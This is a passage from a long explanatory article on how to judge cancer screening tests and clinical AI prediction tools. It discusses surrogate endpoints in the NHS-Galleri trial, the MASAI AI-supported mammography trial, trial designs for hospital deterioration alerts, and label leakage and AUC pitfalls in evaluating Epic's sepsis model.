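Comparing the groups in later rounds alone makes the test look better than it is. A first round of screening finds cancers that have built up over several years, including some that would have caused symptoms in the second year. Finding those early moves them from the second year's count to the first year's, even if their stage hasn't changed. The 14% avoids this problem because it covers all three rounds, but it also includes the early months, when the test had had little time to change anything.

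Reviewers of the evidence have also reached different conclusions. In September 2026, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 10–0 that the test is safe, 6–4 that it is effective, and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The same month, a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial quoted by Levin-Scherz gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

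The 646 diagnoses that screening displaced are good evidence that the test brings some diagnoses forward, so a real fall in stage IV cancers is plausible. It is much less clear that anyone will live longer as a result. NHS-Galleri's *What happens next?* (2026) says a new analysis of cancer stages, with 12 more months of data, will come in 2027, and an analysis of cancer deaths "in a few years time". NHS England's *An update on the ongoing NHS-Galleri trial* says the analysis of deaths will come after five years of follow-up.

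Even that may not settle the matter. Levin-Scherz notes that the trial was too small to detect a difference in mortality. With 1,000 cancer deaths in each group, the estimated death ratio would have a margin of error of about 9% either way, so a real reduction of 6% could easily go undetected.

### When stage can stand in for death

Stage is a good surrogate only if finding a cancer at an earlier stage changes what happens to the patient. In Downey's simulation, no treatment helped the patients, so a test that found their tumours sooner would reduce the number of stage IV diagnoses without preventing any deaths. Some real tumours have already spread invisibly when doctors classify them as early, and diagnosing these patients at stage II instead of stage IV does little to change their outcome.

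The size of the benefit also depends on the cancer. Suppose a test moves 100 diagnoses from a late stage to an early one. If 80% of patients with this cancer die after a late diagnosis and 75% after an early one, the test prevents 5 deaths. For a cancer with death rates of 60% and 10%, it would prevent 50. A multi-cancer trial counts late-stage diagnoses of both kinds together, so a fall of 100 could mean 5 deaths prevented, 50, or any number in between.

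*Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* (Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a trial like NHS-Galleri, using English cancer records and 70,000 simulated people in each group. Depending on how early the test could find a cancer and how well it detected early stages, late-stage diagnoses fell by 6% to 23% over three years, but cancer deaths fell by only 6% to 9% over five years. Lung cancer contributed most to the fall in deaths, but bowel cancer contributed most to the fall in late-stage diagnoses, so a trial could do well on that endpoint mainly by finding cancers for which the NHS already has a screening programme.

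The model was built before the trial's results came out, and only the bottom of its range falls within the trial's interval for the 12 cancers. A more optimistic model, described in epocrates' *Multi cancer early detection test improves patient outcomes study finds*, had forecast that yearly testing would cut late-stage diagnoses by 49% and five-year mortality by 21%. That model used American records and the test's performance in an earlier study of people whose cancer status was already known. Its forecast isn't directly comparable with a three-year trial, but the gap is large enough to show how much a forecast can depend on assumptions about tumour growth.

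Researchers can check a surrogate against past trials that recorded both stage and deaths. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* reports on a study that did this for five cancers. One of the study's investigators said the results probably can't justify using late-stage diagnoses as a surrogate for deaths in multi-cancer trials, because multi-cancer tests also find many cancers for which no past screening trial has shown how stage and deaths relate. GRAIL stands by its endpoint and objects that the analysis was about tests for single cancers. That is true, but the investigator's doubt rests on the same limitation, since no completed multi-cancer trial has mortality results to check against.

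Cancer stage is a more trustworthy substitute for deaths when earlier trials of the same cancer found that fewer late-stage diagnoses went with fewer deaths, and when the new test finds similar tumours that doctors treat in similar ways. Statisticians have formal methods for testing such a substitute. It also matters which stages investigators count. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings*, Houlston warned that finding more early cancers can reflect overdiagnosis. This is a serious objection to treating the 16% rise in stage I and II diagnoses in NHS-Galleri as a benefit. The objection is weaker for the fall in stage IV diagnoses, because finding extra harmless cancers can't lower the number of people whose cancer has spread.

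### The price of waiting for deaths

Trials that count cancer deaths need huge samples because most participants would never have died of the cancer, even without screening. If 1.7% of an unscreened group die of it and screening prevents 13% of those deaths, a trial needs about 50,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting deaths from all causes would avoid arguments about what killed each person, but it requires far larger samples. If half the participants die of something during the trial and screening lowers that share by 0.22 percentage points, each group needs about 800,000 people.

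Trials also need to be larger when people in the control group get screened elsewhere, which researchers call contamination. If a third of the controls get the same screening and the same benefit, the difference between the groups shrinks by a third, and the trial needs 2.25 times as many people to detect it. Contamination tends to increase as a test becomes popular, which is also when the trial's result would be most useful.

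Storing blood samples can reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose each group would have 1,000 cancer deaths without testing, 200 of them among people whose blood would have tested positive. If testing prevents a quarter of those 200 deaths, the totals are 1,000 in the control group and 950 in the tested group, a difference that chance could easily produce. But if a laboratory tests the control group's stored blood after the trial, researchers can compare deaths only among people who tested positive in each group. That difference, 200 against 150, would rarely arise by chance. This comparison would miss any effect on people who tested negative, such as ignoring symptoms because of a reassuring result. A trial of an AI model can use the same method if the model scores the control group's records without showing anyone the scores.

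None of this shortens the wait for deaths to occur. Rosenfeld estimates that a trial of a cancer test with deaths as its endpoint would take close to two decades, by which time the technology would probably be obsolete. An AI system that reads mammograms may go through many versions in that time. Treatments also change. If new drugs start to cure late-stage patients, early detection adds less, and a benefit measured under the old drugs no longer applies. If the test works, people in the control group and everyone outside the trial go without it in the meantime.

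The prostate trial shows that a late result may only partly apply to current practice. Allan Brett, a physician whose commentary appears on Universimed, notes that doctors now use MRI scans more for men with high PSA levels and monitor many low-grade cancers instead of treating them at once. The figure of 12 extra diagnoses per death averted describes the older practice and may overstate the harm of a modern programme. The finding that earlier diagnosis and treatment can prevent deaths from prostate cancer depends less on 1990s practice, but another long trial would be needed to show whether the newer approach prevents as many.

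## Randomized trials of AI predictions

A trial can finish sooner if it compares two ways of reading the same kind of scan and counts an outcome that occurs within two years. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women. All of them had a mammogram, so the trial tested whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms, not whether mammography saves lives. Hospitals have also run randomized trials of AI warnings about patients who may soon deteriorate, with mixed results.

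### Reading mammograms with AI

In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI investigators wanted to know whether AI could replace much of the second reading without causing radiologists to miss more cancers. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to AI-supported or standard reading (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Neither the woman nor the person taking the images knew her group, so the assignment couldn't affect the images.

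In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

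The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found by screening. Harmless cancers rarely become interval cancers because they cause no symptoms, so a system can't lower the rate by finding more of them. But the rate is a surrogate for deaths. Even perfect reading would not bring it to zero, because only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

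The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

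| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if the trial ruled out a 20% increase, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just below that limit. The trial therefore showed that, with AI support, radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without raising the interval cancer rate by 20% or more.

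The trial didn't show that interval cancers fell. Its results are compatible with both a 35% decrease and an 18% increase. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the investigators' more careful statement that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to detect a 12% reduction reliably.

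### Why sensitivity can rise without any benefit

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds. Nobody can count the cancers that remain undiagnosed, so the investigators calculated it as

sensitivity = cancers found by screening / (cancers found by screening + interval cancers).

This gives 262/355 (73.8%) for the control group and 338/420 (80.5%) for the AI group. An extra cancer found by screening raises the percentage even if the cancer would never have caused harm.

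Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. If all the extra cancers were harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. More than two-thirds of the reported improvement could therefore have occurred without any benefit to patients. The rest comes from the lower rate of interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

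Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but after adjusting for group size, doctors diagnosed 64 more in the AI group. If all 64 were dangerous, the control group probably had about as many that nobody had found yet, and its true sensitivity was 63% rather than 74%. If all 64 were harmless, leaving them out lowers the AI group's sensitivity to 77%. If the other cancers were dangerous, the AI group's sensitivity to dangerous cancers could be 3 to 18 percentage points higher than the control group's.

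Screening can find many more cancers without a rise in sensitivity, as happened with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Screening found 68 of them in the AI group and 45 in the control group, but Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives a sensitivity of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. Sensitivity was above 90% in both groups because there were few in situ interval cancers, seven in the AI group and four in the control group.

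*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) argues that the extra cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, since many overdiagnosed cancers are also small and confined to the breast. The tumours' biology is more informative. The AI group had 21 more invasive cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 12 more high-grade in situ cancers. Those 33 are less likely to be harmless, but they make up less than half of the 76 extra cancers that screening found.

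The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59. Earlier detection of dangerous cancers would produce such a gap, but chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten.

### What longer follow-up would settle

If the extra cancers were dangerous, the control group should have more advanced cancers in the following years. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study this and the results of the next screening round.

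The total number of diagnoses will be harder to interpret than in a trial with an unscreened control group. Women in MASAI's control group continue to have mammograms, and the next one may find the 64 missing cancers whether or not they are harmless. Equal totals therefore won't rule out overdiagnosis, because women in both groups may have been overdiagnosed, with those in the AI group learning of their cancers two years earlier.

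Deaths would be the most convincing outcome to compare, but MASAI is probably too small to show a difference. Suppose 40 women in the control group eventually die of cancers that were present at the trial's mammogram, and AI-supported reading would have saved 10 of them. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between 40 deaths in the control group and 30 in the AI group. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), sees a potential decrease in mortality but notes that the two-year follow-up did not cover long-term outcomes. He adds that the trial tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, so the results may differ elsewhere.

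### Choosing what to randomize

MASAI randomized individual mammograms, and the same 16 radiologists read them for both groups. Before each session a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they couldn't choose. But they could have learned from the AI's marks to notice subtle signs, and then found more cancers in the control group too. This spillover makes a tool look less useful than it is. If AI raised detection by 20% in its own group and by 5% in the control group, the trial would show an increase of only 14%.

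Investigators can reduce spillover by randomizing doctors, so that each one always works with the tool or always without it. But hospital patients see several doctors, who talk to one another, so many trials randomize whole wards or hospitals instead. These trials need more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has m patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by

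1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 74 wards of 820 patients each and a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same ward, the divisor is 9.2, so the 60,680 patients provide about as much information as 6,600 patients randomized individually.

Another option is to randomize periods of time. In a University of Michigan trial on children's wards, listed by Syfrah (2025), staff alternate between four weeks with an AI deterioration score and four weeks without it, and the starting condition is chosen at random. When the score is hidden, staff may still remember what they learned while it was shown.

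In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the tool and switch to it in random order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such a trial in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. This design avoids hiding the tool from staff who have already started using it. But more sites have the tool towards the end, so analysts have to separate its effect from anything else that changed over the same period.

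Groups can also affect each other by competing for the same resources. Suppose two wards each have 10 patients who need intensive care, and the hospital has 10 beds for all 20. A bed lowers a patient's risk of death from 60% to 10%. Normally each ward gets five beds and has an average of 3.5 deaths. One ward then starts using an AI alert, asks for beds sooner and gets eight of them. It now has 2 deaths on average, while the other ward has 5. A trial comparing the wards would show 60% fewer deaths with the alert, but the hospital still has an average of 7 deaths in total. Randomizing whole hospitals, each with its own beds, would avoid this error.

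### What a null result can mean

A trial of a prediction also tests how people respond to it. Suppose 100 patients in each group would have a serious event without the tool. In the group that uses the tool, it gives a warning for 80 of them, and staff treat 40 of those differently because of it. The change in treatment prevents the event in 30% of the 40, or 12 patients, so the tool reduces events by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%. The reduction will be close to zero if any of the three factors is close to zero.

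| | Patients with a warning | Patients treated differently | Events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tool | 80 | 40 | 12 |
| Bad forecast | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Ignored alert | 80 | 4 | 1 |
| Ineffective treatment | 80 | 40 | 1 |

Investigators who counted only events would see almost no benefit in the last three cases and couldn't tell them apart. They might also miss the useful tool's benefit, since chance could easily produce a difference between 100 events and 88.

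Researchers running a randomized trial can learn more by also running the model on the control group and hiding the scores from clinicians. This silent trial shows how well the model predicts events under usual care. For example, if 100 control patients had an event, a good model might have given high scores to 80 of them, and a bad model to only 8.

Investigators can then compare only the patients in each group who triggered an alert, as with stored blood samples in a cancer trial. The comparison starts at each patient's first alert because treatment after that may change later scores in the alerted group.

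Investigators need a record of what staff did in both groups to find out whether the alerts changed treatment. The Michigan trial uses a questionnaire after each alert to check whether staff followed the agreed procedure, with a target of at least 80%. High compliance alone wouldn't show that the alerts made a difference. If 80% of patients with an alert got a prompt examination, but so did 75% of control patients with a hidden alert, the alerts changed care for only 5% of patients. If treatment changed a lot but outcomes didn't, either the treatment doesn't help or the trial was too small to detect a benefit.

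A study of 2,740 patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York generated alerts for every patient but sent staff the alerts for only one group, according to Medical Economics (2024). Patients were not randomly assigned to the groups, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results. During the MASAI trial, the AI did not analyse the control group's mammograms. Lång's team has since begun running the AI on those mammograms to compare how radiologists performed on mammograms with similar AI scores.

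A silent trial, in which staff don't see the scores, can also be run before a randomized trial. It costs less and can reveal a bad forecast, but it can't show whether staff will ignore the alerts or whether their response will help.

### Trials of hospital alerts

The review *Information displays for automated surveillance algorithms of in-hospital patient deterioration* (2023) found that only one of ten earlier randomized trials reported a significant effect on its main outcome.

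The Dutch MARS-ED trial did not find that showing emergency doctors a patient's predicted risk of dying within 31 days made a difference, probably because the doctors didn't act on the score. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's plan, and the medical news site ReachMD reports the results for 1,303 patients. The score predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.84. But doctors saw it only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, and they changed the plan for just one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups. A doctor can't tell from a high risk of death which treatment would lower it. Even if the doctors had acted more often, a trial of this size could reliably have detected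 a fall in deaths only if it was about half or more.

Another null result is harder to explain. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (2026), Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomized groups of beds on an 85-bed heart ward at an American hospital. For some beds, a screen showed how the patient's predicted risk was changing, and staff could respond as they saw fit. Across 10,422 hospital visits, the display did not change the number of hours patients spent free of serious events. The score carried some information, because patients with a large spike in predicted risk stayed in hospital twice as long as others.

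Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display, and the analysis excluded those patients from then on. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that sicker patients tended to move towards the displays. Excluding them may have made the control group look healthier than it was and hidden a benefit of the display. The choice of outcome could also have hidden a benefit, because emergency transfers to intensive care counted as serious events. If the display led staff to save a patient's life by transferring them sooner, the transfer would still have counted against the display.

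The largest positive result comes from a trial of CONCERN. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomized 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The model uses patterns in nurses' records, such as extra checks on a patient, because nurses record more when they are worried. It shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon. The risk of death was 36% lower in units with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.78), while unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% higher, which suggests that staff acted on the warnings. CONCERN didn't require any particular response either, so the lack of a required response can't fully explain the null result on the heart ward.

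The size of the benefit is less certain than the interval suggests:

- NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one death prevented per 250 patients. These figures are unadjusted, and the comparison group included 12 intensive care units against 9 in the CONCERN group, so it would probably have had more deaths anyway. The 36% figure does adjust for time in intensive care.
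- The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. Someone who had an unplanned transfer and died afterwards was not in the count. By the trial's adjusted ratios, CONCERN led to about 100 more transfers and about 100 fewer deaths of the kind it counted, so this could explain the whole difference only if nearly all the extra transfers ended in death.
- Units in the same hospital may have competed for intensive care beds. If so, some of the benefit may have come at the expense of patients in the comparison group.
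- The interval is about as narrow as it would be if patients on the same ward were no more alike than patients on different wards. The analysis was meant to allow for such similarities, but may not have done so fully. An interval twice as wide would still exclude no effect.

Sepsis alerts have changed treatment in some trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review, describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% in the control group. In another trial, the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with these alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and the median patient spent 24.1 of the 28 days after arrival alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

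Both results cover only patients with sepsis, so they could improve merely because the alert leads doctors to diagnose milder cases, as can happen with cancer survival figures. Comparing everyone who arrived at the emergency department would avoid this problem.

Comparing patients according to whether staff responded to an alert is even riskier. In a non-randomized study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), patients had fewer cardiac arrests and deaths when staff acted on the AI system's alerts. A ward with enough nurses may respond to more alerts and also give better care in other ways, so its patients could do better even if the alerts were useless. The stepped-wedge trial that Kim and colleagues describe can avoid this problem by comparing all patients, including those whose alerts staff ignored, before and after each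 hospital's randomly chosen starting date.

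## Hospital studies where treatment hides the outcome

Most of the evidence on Epic's sepsis model, one of the most widely used hospital alarms, comes from comparing its predictions with patients' records, not from randomized trials. Doctors' decisions affect those records. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics, and those orders affect both the alarm's score and whether the patient later counts as having had sepsis. When doctors expect that a patient in a coma will never recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. In both situations, a prediction can match the record even if it was useless or wrong.

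### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the data

Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

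No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the records afterwards. Under Sepsis-3, a common definition in research, a patient has sepsis if their organs begin to fail around the time a doctor suspects an infection. Researchers infer this suspicion from records that the doctor ordered a culture (a lab test for microbes in blood or another fluid) and gave antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody noticed therefore doesn't count as a case. If a silent model flagged that patient, the evaluation would record a false alarm, even though this is the kind of patient an alarm could help most.

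Doctors' orders can also make a useless alarm look good. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a doctor orders a blood culture. Of 1,000 patients, 50 meet the definition of sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 45 of those 50 beforehand, and for 95 of the other 950 patients. The alarm catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, which gives it an AUC of 0.90, but every alert goes to a doctor who already suspects an infection. Researchers call this label leakage. It is a real risk for version 1 of the Epic model, which uses antibiotics as an input.

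Alerts can also create cases if staff see them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients whose organs are failing for reasons other than infection. To be safe, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 30 of them. Those 30 now meet the definition of sepsis, so 30% of the alerts count as correct in the records.

### Version 1 before and after doctors acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test as signs of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

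| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis. Before doctors suspected sepsis, then, the model was no better at finding it than picking patients at random.

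Label leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because early predictions are harder for any model. At the first sign of suspicion, the typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders for tests and drugs, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded predictions made after the first sign of suspicion, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model's loss of 0.09 roughly measures how much harder early prediction is. The Epic model's larger loss of 0.15 suggests that it also depended on doctors' orders.

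Version 1 also did poorly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston, where staff could see the alerts. Sensitivity for sepsis within six hours of an alert was 14.7%, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun.

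Even the 14.7% sensitivity is a high estimate. It comes from 550 patients who developed sepsis within six hours after an alert and 3,180 who had sepsis without any alert. The calculation leaves out another 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came at other times, many of them too late. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity is 10%. Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that the alert may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, which would make the alert look more accurate than it was.

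Doctors still treated the 3,180 patients who had no alert. They may have missed other cases of sepsis, but the study could not count those because it included only patients whom doctors had suspected of having it.

### Version 2 against the doctors

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had just started using version 2. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, better than the 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, version 2's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

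At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the health system. These medians cover only the patients the model caught, so in the system with the shortest lead time, at most about 30% of all patients with sepsis got a warning 1.4 hours or more before their doctors' first order. The study also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour in hospital and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

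The lead times are hard to interpret because staff could see the alerts. Suppose an alert at 2:00 leads a doctor to order a culture at 2:10, for a recorded lead time of ten minutes. The alert saved almost two hours if the doctor would otherwise have waited until 4:00, but no time if the doctor was about to order the culture anyway. As with a cancer found early by screening, an earlier warning helps only if earlier treatment works better.

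Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have affected doctors' orders and inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was probably small, partly because sepsis was no more common than before. But all four health systems had previously used version 1. If its alerts were already leading doctors to treat some patients who didn't have sepsis, version 2 could have had the same effect without changing the total number of patients counted as having sepsis.

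A silent trial avoids this problem, and version 2 has performed well in one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the northeastern US. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It didn't fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture or for intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate test.

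Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that the model lost no significant accuracy before doctors recognized sepsis is too strong, given the lactate result. In the Michigan study, a lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of sepsis cases, so often only the predictions made before that test were made before doctors suspected sepsis. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from a change in which patients the analysis compared. Still, version 2's AUC of 0.75 is much better than version 1's 0.47, and version 2 probably detects some cases before doctors do.

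The model's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers define sepsis. Using the same visits and scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to rate hospitals' sepsis care and 0.85 under the one it uses for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

The moment when a patient meets the definition of sepsis may be the wrong thing to predict. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, asked 153 clinicians to read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. In the silent trial, the median alert came 3.4 hours before onset at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false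 alarms. An alert can therefore come before the patient meets the definition but after a doctor would want to start treatment. However, sepsis may be easier to recognize in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUCs given so far for the Epic model use one score per patient, usually the highest. But staff get alerts one at a time and have to decide each time whether to act. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of the model on 31,951 hospital stays while it ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals. On the same stays, the AUC was 0.86 with one score per patient and 0.62 with every prediction counted.

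The patient-level AUC used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. These periods differ in length, and a high score is more likely in a longer period.

Even random numbers can produce a high AUC under this method. Suppose a computer draws a random number for each patient every hour. A patient with sepsis has 8 numbers, and a patient without sepsis has only 3 because they go home after three hours. Each of the 11 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis has the highest number with probability 8/11. The AUC would be 0.73, although the numbers contain no information about sepsis. If the patient without sepsis stayed for 24 hours, the AUC would be 8/32, or 0.25.

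Real scores change more slowly than this, so the effect is smaller. In the Boston study, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which would tend to raise the AUC. In the Michigan study, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the definition after a median of 5 hours. The AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before that point may therefore understate how well version 1 ranked patients.

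A patient-level AUC can also be high because many of the comparisons are easy. In the silent trial by Dutta and colleagues, two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Once an hour, starting two hours after admission, Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and recorded whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then calculated the AUC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This keeps the model's AUC from rising just because it gives higher scores soon after admission, when most sepsis begins.

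Wong and colleagues report higher prediction-level AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. This may be partly because their health systems, unlike the Boston hospitals, had adapted the model to local patients. The two teams may also have combined the hourly results differently.

Counting false alarms by prediction gives a higher total than counting them by patient. If a patient's hourly score stays above the threshold for ten hours and sepsis never develops, that is one false alarm counted by patient but ten counted by prediction. The Boston study had 6 false alarms for every correct one counted by patient, and 24 counted by prediction.

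Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early alerts were silencing later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. The lower AUC doesn't prove that silencing harms patients, because the scoring counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even if it led a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

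The better way of scoring depends on what the alert is for. If a single alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting patients makes sense, as long as the periods are comparable. If staff have to examine the patient after every alert, the prediction-level figures better indicate how much of that work will be wasted.

### When a prognosis leads to the death it predicts

After a cardiac arrest, doctors may restart a patient's heart, but the patient may remain in a coma because the brain has gone without oxygen. Doctors then use several tests to judge the chance of recovery. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support.

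Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, accept that withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis can be reasonable, but point out that the patient's death doesn't show whether the prognosis was right. They call a prognosis "transformative" if the patient would have recovered with continued life support, and "operative" if the outcome would have been poor anyway. Both kinds of patient die once life support stops, so researchers can't tell them apart from the records.

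Withdrawing life support from patients whom a test marks as hopeless can make the test look much safer than it is. Among patients who could recover, the share that the test marks as hopeless is its false-positive rate. Suppose 100 patients would recover with continued treatment, and the test marks 10 of them as hopeless. If doctors withdraw life support from 8 of those 10, those 8 die and the other 92 recover. Only 2 of the 92 were marked as hopeless, so the false-positive rate appears to be about 2% instead of 10%. If doctors withdraw life support from all 10, it appears to be zero.

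A silent trial of a new AI model doesn't solve this problem, because doctors still withdraw life support based on older tests. If an older test wrongly predicts that a patient won't recover and the new model correctly predicts recovery, the patient dies and the model's prediction counts as a mistake. A model trained on such records can also learn the older test's errors. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether nerve signals reach the brain. Its estimated false-positive rate is 7.7%.

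### Asking experts what would have happened

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in the missing outcomes by asking experts. They studied 2,391 patients treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022 who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 either became brain-dead or were still unresponsive when they left.

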